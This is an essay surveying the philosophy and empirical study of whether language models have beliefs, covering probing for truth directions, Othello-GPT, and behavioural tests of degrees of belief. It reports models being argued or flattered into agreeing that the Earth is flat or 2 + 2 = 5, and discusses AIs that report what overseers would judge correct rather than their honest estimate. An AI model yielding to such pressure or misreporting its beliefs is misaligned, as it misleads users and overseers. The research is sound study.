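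Inquiry is the ability to find something out, then speak and act on the result. If a system is asked about the pot across the room and answers "full" with no way of looking inside, it fails this check even if the pot is full.

Persistence means that the state lasts as long as the claim about it requires, even when the topic and wording change. ChatGPT 4.5, a model from early 2025, failed to show this when Schwitzgebel asked it whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes preferred waffles and sometimes eggs, though anyone who saw only one reply could have mistaken it for a settled opinion. Later models may be more consistent.

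The accounts differ over which of these a believer must pass:

| | Content | Guidance | Revision | Inquiry | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Yes, fixed by the whole pattern of behaviour | Yes | Yes, as part of acting rationally | Not strictly, but it makes the content more definite | Yes, long enough to show a pattern |
| Representationalism | Yes, in an internal state | Yes | Usually, as part of the state's causal role | No | Long enough for the state to do its work |
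| Dispositional accounts | Yes, fixed by the dispositions | Yes, including feelings for Schwitzgebel | Yes | Only where it belongs to the pattern | Yes |
| Shanahan's view | No separate requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the word to apply without caveats | No separate requirement |

Guidance is the safest check to start with, because a system that fails it has no beliefs on any of these accounts. Inquiry is the most disputed check. A completely paralysed person can't walk over to the pot but may still have beliefs about it, and someone without access to a map can still believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Inquiry matters most for facts that change, such as whether the pot is full.

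Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should fit together over time, so their conditions offer little help with revision or persistence. They treat those conditions as matters of degree, as are the five checks. A chatbot might pass every check except inquiry when the subject is Rwanda and fail most of them when it is waffles, so it is usually better to ask whether a chatbot believes a particular claim than whether it has beliefs at all.

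### From "we learn from it" to "it knows"

Hofweber and colleagues reject what they call the easiest argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models know a lot about the world, and knowing something involves believing it. They accept that knowledge requires belief, but consider the argument too simple.

The first step of the argument wrongly assumes that if we can learn from something, it must know something. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow knows nothing about them. A chatbot that reliably names the capital of France is a good source, but so is an encyclopedia, which doesn't know anything either, so reliability doesn't show that the chatbot knows the answer. To show that, we would first have to show that the chatbot has a belief, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

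Passing all five checks would not be enough for knowledge either. Suppose a user means to type "Tuesday" but types "Thursday", and the organiser has just moved the meeting to Thursday without the user knowing. The chatbot plans around Thursday, stays with it when the topic changes, and would switch if it saw good evidence against it. If the chatbot has a belief here, the belief is true only by luck, so the chatbot doesn't know when the meeting is.

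A few philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief, and Schwitzgebel suggested as much in 2008. If he is right, then even if chatbots know things, that would not prove they believe anything.

### Stopping short of a verdict

Some philosophers prefer to describe chatbots without deciding whether they believe anything. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets them do this because it covers only how a system behaves. An interpretationist will think that a quasi-belief of the right kind is a belief, while a representationalist will want to examine the system's internals first. Both can still attribute quasi-beliefs to the same chatbot and use them to predict what it will do.

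Schwitzgebel suggests a similar term, belief*, which does not require consciousness. A language model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, brings it up when it is relevant to other questions, rarely denies it or claims ignorance, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and does not abandon it without new evidence. He thought that the models of early 2025 met this standard for widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then gave the atomic numbers and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. Because it gave both answers in one reply, it hardly believed* either.

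He also expects people to drop the asterisk. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, the people who work with it will say it thinks the pills are there, and in time that may become part of what "thinks" literally means. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but don't assess, a more deliberate change. They raise the possibility that language models differ so much from any earlier mind that our present concept of belief gives no definite answer, and that we should redesign it. That could well be right for borderline cases, but we would still have to decide what the new concept should track, and the five checks are among the obvious candidates.

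Scientists often report how confident a model is that something is true, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that they generally mean it literally. The reports look like descriptions of fact, and scientists support them with measurements. Keeling and Street also consider two ways of reading the reports as shorthand. The first, that they are only about the probability of the next token, doesn't fit because the claims in question are about the world, for example that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and not about which token follows which. The second is that scientists only want the model to produce useful figures, so that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% turn out to be true. But many of these scientists say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they warn that a model could produce good figures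 by imitating a person whose figures are good. That warning makes sense only if the model has a real state of confidence to report or misreport.

This is a good argument about what the scientists mean, though it is strongest for research on honesty, and Keeling and Street allow that some scientists may speak loosely. It also shows a problem with stopping at quasi-belief. An honest model and a perfect imitator that behave the same way have the same quasi-beliefs, so quasi-belief can't capture the difference these researchers care about. But meaning a claim literally doesn't make it true, as when people say that a house is haunted. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but judge the evidence inconclusive. If models have no such states, the scientists' claims about those states are all false.

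Even if the states exist, the usual methods may not measure them. One method estimates confidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In the earlier Burundi example, changing the temperature alone would move the result from about 94% to about 67%, even though the network stays the same. Under a common setting that ignores unlikely tokens, every answer would be Burundi, giving a confidence of 100%. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no tokens excluded, which here gives the network's own figure of 80%. They add that nobody has yet explained why even this figure should reflect how confident the model is.

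Hofweber and colleagues propose to work from the probabilities directly. They ask the model whether a claim $p$ is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, $as(p)$, do the same for all the ways of saying no, $ds(p)$, and define the model's degree of belief as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

If the model gives 0.6 to some form of yes, 0.2 to some form of no and 0.2 to evasive replies, its degree of belief is 0.6 out of 0.8, or 0.75. This converts probabilities of words into a degree of belief in a claim about the world, and evasive replies no longer lower the result. But the formula rests on the assumption that the model has beliefs to measure, and it is not meant for models that have learned to lie. It would also produce a number for a base model that merely continues quiz transcripts.

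## Judging the bare model

A bare model only returns a probability for each possible next token, so it looks like the easiest case to decide. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* argues that a bare model has no beliefs. The argument is largely about the meaning of "know", but it also includes a testable claim about what can happen inside a network.

### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan thinks that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing, even though the question seems to be about the Moon. The model replies "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan compares this with two other prompts, "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which produces "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle", which produces "little star". The reply about Armstrong is true of the real world, the reply about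 Frodo is true only in Tolkien's novels, and "little star" just completes a rhyme. These differences matter to people, but in all three cases the model is predicting likely next words.

In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. At bottom, all a bare model does is predict which tokens follow a sequence.
2. Some of the sequences it predicts are true sentences, but only people treat those as special. To the model they are sequences like any others.
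3. So the most we could say the model knows is which words tend to follow which.
4. Knowing which word usually completes a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing which country that neighbour is.
5. To call the model's success at prediction knowledge of geography is therefore a category mistake, which means treating one kind of thing as if it were another.

Shanahan defends step 4 with the nursery rhyme. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

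Step 4 is right, but it doesn't rule out having both kinds of knowledge. An actor who knows the lines of a play about the French Revolution may also know the history, which may help her remember the lines. No fact helps anyone predict the next word of the rhyme, but a fact about Rwanda does help predict "Burundi", and a network might make that prediction by using an internal state that is about the country.

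Shanahan considers this possibility but replies that the mechanisms inside the model, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words it predicts. He argues that the model can't compare its words with any outside reality or check whether other speakers agree. It is like an encyclopedia, which contains the fact about Burundi without knowing it. He allows that a model may encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures, but thinks this only makes it a more complete store of information.

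The encyclopedia comparison shows that storing a fact and knowing it are different. But the sentences in an encyclopedia don't interact, whereas a network computes with what it stores, so we have to ask what it computes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply to Shanahan with the example of an investor who cares only about her returns. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs them to make money. Similarly, a network trained only to predict might predict best by keeping track of what is true. They don't claim that it must, because forming beliefs sometimes brings no advantage. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

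In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan later objects that a bare model is too passive for the word "belief". This objection doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so nothing researchers find there could refute it.

### Othello without a board

Researchers often use probes to find out whether a network keeps track of some feature of its input. They run many inputs through the network and record its internal activity at one layer, which is a long list of numbers for each token. They then train the probe to predict the feature from those numbers alone. If it succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the numbers carry information about the feature.

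The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Goldstein and Levinstein use as their main case study. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A typical list began "F5 D6 C3 D3". The lists didn't include the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to give high probabilities to legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

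That figure alone doesn't show that the network represents the board, because its activity might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the position from them. So the researchers changed the part of the activity that the probe read as the colour of a square, and left the list of moves as it was. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even for positions that no legal sequence of moves can reach, which the network can't have seen in training.

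So training on sequences alone can produce an internal state that tracks something other than the sequence, and the network can use that state to make its predictions. This is a serious problem for Shanahan's claim about internal mechanisms. However, Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board. The text of an atlas doesn't determine where Burundi is, since an atlas can be wrong. There is also evidence that Othello-GPT uses thousands of one-off rules, instead of a few general ones, to get from the board to its next move.

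### Looking for truth

Other researchers have looked for a state that tracks truth in general. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half true ("Tripoli is a city in Libya") and the rest false ("Rome is the name of a country"). They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and their probes did much worse on negated sentences. At one layer, accuracy fell from 82% on plain statements about science to 37% on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to 57%.

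Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave it pairs consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and trained it to output numbers $p$ between 0 and 1 that made this sum small:

$$\left(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\right)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term of the formula pushes the two numbers to add up to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving every claim 0.5. The method was often more than 80% accurate, but many properties besides truth can satisfy the formula. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences, the probe for the last layer gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones an average of 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

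The 37% is more interesting, because guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that does clearly worse than guessing has probably found something connected with truth and is reading it the wrong way round. Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise. They found two relevant directions in the network's activity: a general truth direction, $g$, and another, $s$, whose meaning flips when a sentence contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true sentence and $-1$ for a false one. The relevant activity is then roughly $\tau(g+s)$ for affirmative sentences and $\tau(g-s)$ for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will learn to look for $g+s$, so its score for a negated sentence will be

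$$(g+s)\cdot\tau(g-s)=\tau\left(|g|^2-|s|^2\right).$$

If $s$ is the stronger of the two, this always has the wrong sign, so the probe will classify true sentences as false and false ones as true.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern, but only in some layers. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain factual statements separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. In the middle layers, the probes got them right. The early layers may register which words belong together, such as "earth" and "sun", while the network takes account of "not" only later. Levinstein and Herrmann tested layers 52, 56 and 60 of a sixty-layer model, so they may have missed the most useful layers.

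*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also makes it harder to speak of a single truth direction. The paper describes training a probe on several domains together, including definitions, empirical facts and fiction, then removing the direction it found, training another, and repeating the process. The first five directions were all highly accurate across every domain. Removing the general directions revealed others that worked mainly in one domain. So the network has a fairly general way of marking statements as correct, along with more domain-specific ones. But a direction that works for both fact and fiction can't by itself distinguish what is true of the Moon from what is true of the Shire, which was Shanahan's point about the three prompts. The network would need some other state to do that.

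Another problem is that a probe limited to "true" and "false" has to classify even statements about which the network has no information. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise the assumptions behind earlier probes and propose one with more than two possible answers.

### Why predicting words might involve truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a network would develop such a direction. They think true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who says the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.09% of the events mentioned as certainly not having happened. Two mentions from the same article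 were both of this kind 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the rate of about 0.044% expected if such mentions were scattered at random.

The researchers then built a miniature version of the problem. Each training example had two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion $\rho$ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that can tell from "Paris" that it is in a correct example can predict "British" with more confidence. With a very large number of possible attributes, this saves it

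$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of error on the last word. The saving is one bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The networks first memorised which attribute went with which subject, then more slowly developed a direction that separated true examples from false ones. In the simplest version, the network compares the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and a later step that rescales the activity turns this cancellation into a more confident prediction.

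This undermines step 2 of Shanahan's argument, since the network does treat true sentences differently from false ones. But "true" here means only that the training data usually pairs that subject with that attribute. If most of the training text had put Tanzania south of Rwanda, the network would have treated "Burundi" as the error. Shanahan could say that the network is therefore sensitive to what people write and not to the truth, but that isn't enough to rule out belief. Someone who had learned all their geography from a bad atlas would also get Rwanda wrong, and we would say they had a false belief. The network's dependence on its training text does mean that a probe's success on well-known facts can't show whether the network represents how things are or how people usually say they are.

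### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein use five conditions from philosophical theories of representation to decide what these states represent. The states should carry information about the world, help cause the system's output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, counting training as the selection process.

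Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets the conditions on information and causation, and researchers have found similar states in models trained on ordinary language. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" after "I ate these". If researchers change its internal state for grammatical number from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state.

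The evidence about structure is more relevant to Alice's question about Rwanda. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to read the locations of places from the activity of Meta's Llama 2 models, and the predicted locations resembled a real map. If a model has a state that places Burundi south of Rwanda, that state can be right or wrong. But finding such a map doesn't show that the model uses it to answer Alice's question. To test that, researchers could move Burundi north of Rwanda in the model's internal map and see whether the answer changed.

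The evidence about reasoning is mixed. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer, and that it used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. That is hard to explain if it only stores sentences. But some models that learn that A is B fail to work out that B is A. Someone who learned that Burundi is the country south of Rwanda, but couldn't say which country is north of Burundi, would seem to have learned a phrase rather than a fact about the map.

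Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, and these results support that view. But they don't claim to have shown that models have beliefs, because belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They concede that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to a degree. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a system can represent something without taking it to be true, as in imagination.

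### Libraries and librarians

If a bare model has no beliefs, we need another explanation of how it can produce new, meaningful sentences. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that it works like a library, which only passes on what people have written, rather than like a librarian, who has beliefs and intentions and can say something new.

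They begin by defending the library view. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty copier by accident, because a biographer wrote the original words about him. A program that picked words at random might also happen to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but the string would mean no more than the same words formed by wind in sand. A language model falls between the two. Its sentences are new, but they make sense because its training text does, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Its sentences can therefore inherit their meaning from human writing without the model believing anything.

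Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to pick a historical figure, make up a name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", evidently Robespierre, who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the people who fine-tuned the model, its creators, the user or the reader, and have doubts about each. A simpler explanation is that the system intended the name to stand for Robespierre. An interpretationist would take the success of that explanation as evidence that the system has intentions and beliefs.

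This is some evidence for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true, but weak evidence about the bare model, because ChatGPT is a fine-tuned dialogue system. Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without that fine-tuning could do the same, but they haven't shown it. Also, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre only because of the story around the name, and a bare model produces no story until another program samples its tokens and feeds them back.

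### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs from evidence inside a network unless they also study how the system behaves in different settings. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some purpose, whether or not you believe it. A barrister might accept during a trial that her client is innocent. She will reason from that and keep her arguments consistent with it, so a probe of her brain in court might find a state that looked just like a belief. We could tell the difference by talking to her at home, or by asking her to bet her own money on the client's innocence. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede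 think current probes are too coarse to detect this difference.

Behaviour also has limits as evidence of belief. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those readings, but have no measurements of sunshine. One version of the AI reports its best guess about the sunshine, while another reports whatever the developers would judge to be correct. Both could get perfect scores in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that training produces the honest version, even if the feedback is never wrong. Their theorem is about training, but anyone who tries to detect beliefs from behaviour has a similar problem.

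It therefore makes sense to combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could put the sentence about Burundi in a quiz, a novel and a liar's speech, and check whether the internal state that marks it as true stays the same while the probabilities change. If the state stayed the same, it would look more like a belief than something the model accepts for the sake of one text.

### The bare model and the five checks

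A bare model can pass the content check for many stable facts. The evidence is strongest for simple, well-known facts, such as Burundi's location, and weaker where the model handles negated or reversed sentences badly. The model has no state representing whether the pot across the room is full. It also passes the persistence check for stable facts because its weights don't change, though an encyclopedia passes that check too.

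Guidance is harder to judge. Editing a model's internal states changes the probabilities it gives to words, so the model does more than store information. But a good text predictor should give a high probability to "flat" when the text is by someone who thinks the Earth is flat. A novelist likewise writes things she doesn't believe when she writes dialogue for a foolish character, but we can learn what she believes from what she says and does the rest of the time. We have no such separate evidence for a bare model, because everything it produces is a prediction about some text, so at best it passes this check in part.

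The same problem affects revision. If the context includes a correction from a reliable source, the probabilities will often change, but this may only mean that the model predicts the writer will accept the correction. The weights stay the same, and the change disappears when the model runs on a text without the correction. The bare model fails the inquiry check outright, since it can't look anything up or ask a question until another program samples from it.

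A representationalist could reasonably say that a bare model has something close to a belief about Burundi, if further experiments show that it uses the relevant state widely enough. An interpretationist has very little behaviour to interpret, and Shanahan thinks the model is too passive for the word "belief" to apply. So nobody has yet shown that the bare model literally believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, though the claim isn't the obvious category mistake that Shanahan took it for. We can more safely say that the model represents Burundi as being south of Rwanda, which is more than we could say of an encyclopedia.

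## Judging a dialogue system with no additions

Alice can ask a dialogue system about Rwanda, be told that Burundi lies to the south, and dispute the answer. She can't do any of this with a bare model. But without additions, the system can draw only on what training encoded in its weights and what the conversation contains.

### Why Shanahan says no

Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to attribute beliefs to a bare model, but not to a whole system, which could in principle check its words against something outside itself. He thinks a simple question-answering chatbot, which he calls BOT, doesn't do this and so has no beliefs.

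Shanahan compares BOT with Bob. When Bob tells Alice that he thinks the country is Burundi, he can check by looking at a map, searching online, asking someone who has been there or arguing the matter out. All of these rely on standards of truth that he shares with other people. BOT can produce the words "true" and "false" but can't use them in all the ways Bob can. Shanahan holds that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can, in general, update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. On this view, BOT could name every capital city correctly without having beliefs about any of them.

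He also denies that BOT means to tell Alice anything. Bob, unlike BOT, knows that a person is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes. Shanahan thinks it is wrong, even in casual talk, to say that BOT knows someone is there. In the later *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he finds it perfectly natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of, although he still counts this as loose talk.

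### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT already has beliefs. They start from what any user can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. If you ask for help with a weekend in Paris, it makes suggestions. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you tell it that the author was Gareth Evans, it admits the mistake and corrects its reply.

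"Going Whole Hog" then links answering questions to other mental states. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. On this argument, anyone who grants that ChatGPT answers questions must also grant that it has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, which is the "whole hog" of the title.

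This resembles the argument, which Hofweber and colleagues found too easy, that a model knows things because we learn them from it. But Cappelen and Dever start from the model's answering questions, which tracks in the snow don't do. They also claim only that answering is strong evidence of belief, not a guarantee of it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation does little to change our minds. They treat Searle's Chinese Room as the same kind of mere possibility.

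Someone might accept that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but deny that it knew the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers infer knowledge from answers whenever they set an exam. They add that if Claude doesn't know any geography, its run of correct answers looks like an unexplained fluke. This second point is too strong, because training on accurate text would explain the answers, just as careful editing explains why an encyclopedia is accurate. The comparison with exams is better, but teachers trust exams because they know roughly how students get the right answers, and they stop trusting them when a student has smuggled in the textbook. The dispute is about whether a network's stored geography is more like the student's learning or the smuggled book, and both explanations are plausible, unlike Jones's innocence.

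### Marbles and witnesses

One of Cappelen and Dever's two replies to the demand for updating is that many people are dogmatic and ignore evidence, yet still have beliefs. This doesn't fully answer Shanahan's point, because even a dogmatic person changes her mind throughout the day about whether it is raining or where she left her keys. He could say that she has the general ability to update but fails to use it on a few subjects.

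Their other reply is that ChatGPT does update. They told it that a marble had been drawn at random from a bag of 1,000, of which 999 were red and large and one was blue and small. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to 0%. Asked for the colour, it said only that the marble was "highly likely" to be blue, which is a little too cautious. ChatGPT may well have seen similar exercises in training, but it did revise its answer in the right direction when given new evidence. So a dialogue system can pass the revision check within a conversation, at least on an easy problem.

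Shanahan also holds that belief requires contact with the world. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering a fact. A user who describes her marbles connects the system to them through her words, much as our eyes connect us to things through light. A critic might object that people, unlike the system, can check one source against another, for example by touching what they see. Cappelen and Dever respond that we can also check testimony against further testimony, and that nobody can step outside all of their evidence to compare it with the world.

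Testimony is enough for belief. Most people's beliefs about Rwanda, for example, come entirely from others. But a plain dialogue system can get new testimony only from its user. If she has misread the label on the bag, the system can ask her to look again, and it can notice if her account conflicts with what it learned in training, but it can't consult anyone else. This is still more than the bare model can do. Asked about the pot across the room, a dialogue system could reply, "Could you look inside and tell me?", and then use the answer. It passes the inquiry check only as far as the user is willing to look on its behalf.

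It is harder to say what evidence the system has for facts that nobody has mentioned in the conversation, such as that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever reject the suggestion that the training text told it so, because the network didn't yet understand English and so nobody could tell it anything. They propose that its inclination to continue a sentence with "Ulaanbaatar" is itself evidence, just as an English speaker's feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical is evidence about English. But English grammar depends partly on what English speakers find acceptable, whereas the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what a chatbot is inclined to say. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that differences between the two kinds of training might matter.

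They suggest, as a rough model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs, that it believes something because it is inclined to say it. Whether this is plausible depends on whether the inclination also guides the system's choices, which the guidance check tests.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a test of this. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a patient from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it was whether a certain player was the werewolf in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. In the third, it was which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

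Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 prompts for each case. Three asked how likely the outcome was, as a number, as a choice among ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked only what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. Four gave a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%". Four offered a bet, and four said how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder matched the figures across the thresholds, bets and comparisons of errors. For example, a bet that wins four points or loses one is worth taking whenever the probability is above 20%, so it calls for the same choice as the 20% threshold.

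If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, one number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this hidden number $z$, which lies between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt $j$, they assume that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $a_j=1$ means that the model answers yes. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ depend on the prompt but not on the patient. Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The model's threshold for the prompt is the value of $z$ at which yes and no are equally likely, which occurs when $\operatorname{logit}(z)=-\alpha_j/\beta_j$. These restrictions matter because, with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behaviour. Wilder explains on his blog that having beliefs takes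 more than being predictable, because the predictions have to come from supposing that the system acts sensibly on what it believes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $z$ is 0.3 for one patient, that the model's threshold on the 20% prompt really is 20%, and that $\beta_j=2$. The odds that the model recommends screening are then the square of the patient's odds divided by the threshold odds. The patient's odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the threshold odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing gives 1.71, and squaring that gives 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 2.94/3.94, or about 75%. For a patient with $z=0.1$, the same calculation gives about 16%.

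Now suppose the model is biased against bets, and its threshold on the matching bet is 40%. For the first patient, it will accept the bet only 29% of the time. It will usually recommend screening but decline the bet, although the two decisions call for the same choice. A single degree of belief explains both answers, even though they look contradictory.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and the hidden number accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made almost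 no difference.

For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two framings in two domains and tested them on the remaining framing in the remaining domain. They also got over 90% as much predictive success from the answer to one plain question about the probability as from all the other answers together. Weaker models often set a higher threshold for bets than for the equivalent instructions, as in the invented example, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the study dropped any case in which a model gave an unreadable answer, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

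This is good evidence that strong systems pass the guidance check on problems of this sort. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of it and still deny that the models believe anything. A short program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age and medical history, compare it with a threshold, and get a perfect score on the medical decisions. Few people would say it believed the patient was ill. But that program couldn't follow a game of Werewolf, or make sense of a bet its programmer hadn't foreseen. Dennett's enriched thermostat similarly came closer to having beliefs as its internal states came to matter in more kinds of situation.

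Another limitation is that every prompt repeated the whole case, so a model could have worked out its answer afresh each time. Its consistency would then show that it judges patients consistently, not that it holds a lasting opinion about this patient.

### Opinions that form along the way

Smolin and Wilder's other main experiment comes closer to testing for a lasting opinion. They took 30 cases from each domain and asked two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about how likely the unknown was, without asking for a figure. They collected five separate passages of reasoning per case from each model. They then continued each passage five separate times, asking for a probability each time. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain.

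Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different ones, and the passage typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. With 20 passages per case and all 16 prompts, Smolin and Wilder also found that answers given after one passage helped to predict answers given after another, but that answers given after the same passage usually predicted better. So some of the apparent belief comes from the weights, which all the continuations share, and some forms during the conversation. This matters for deciding whether the believer is the model or the instance.

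The loop makes this second part possible by feeding the model's own reasoning back to it as text. But the model might follow that text without having formed the opinion itself, as a new doctor might follow a colleague's notes. To investigate this, researchers could give a model passages written by a different model and see whether its answers follow them as closely as they follow its own.

### Talking a chatbot out of arithmetic

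All of these prompts were cooperative. Users can also argue, flatter and insist, which makes Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about unstable answers more pressing.

Earlier studies, summarised in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), found mixed results. Moore and colleagues reworded and translated questions, and found models reasonably consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones. Wilie and colleagues tested whether models change a conclusion when new information calls for it. Even large models did little better than chance, sometimes giving up conclusions too readily and sometimes failing to revise them when they should have.

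Sokol and colleagues went further and tried to make models abandon claims that almost nobody doubts. They argued that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. Without offering any evidence for the falsehoods, they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and can't check it, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it was arguing.

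Every model gave way at some point. Appeals to friendship were enough for the older ones, usually within three to eight turns. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted these appeals but gave way to a longer argument. They first conceded that they couldn't independently validate their own reasoning, then accepted that they therefore couldn't rule out the false claim.

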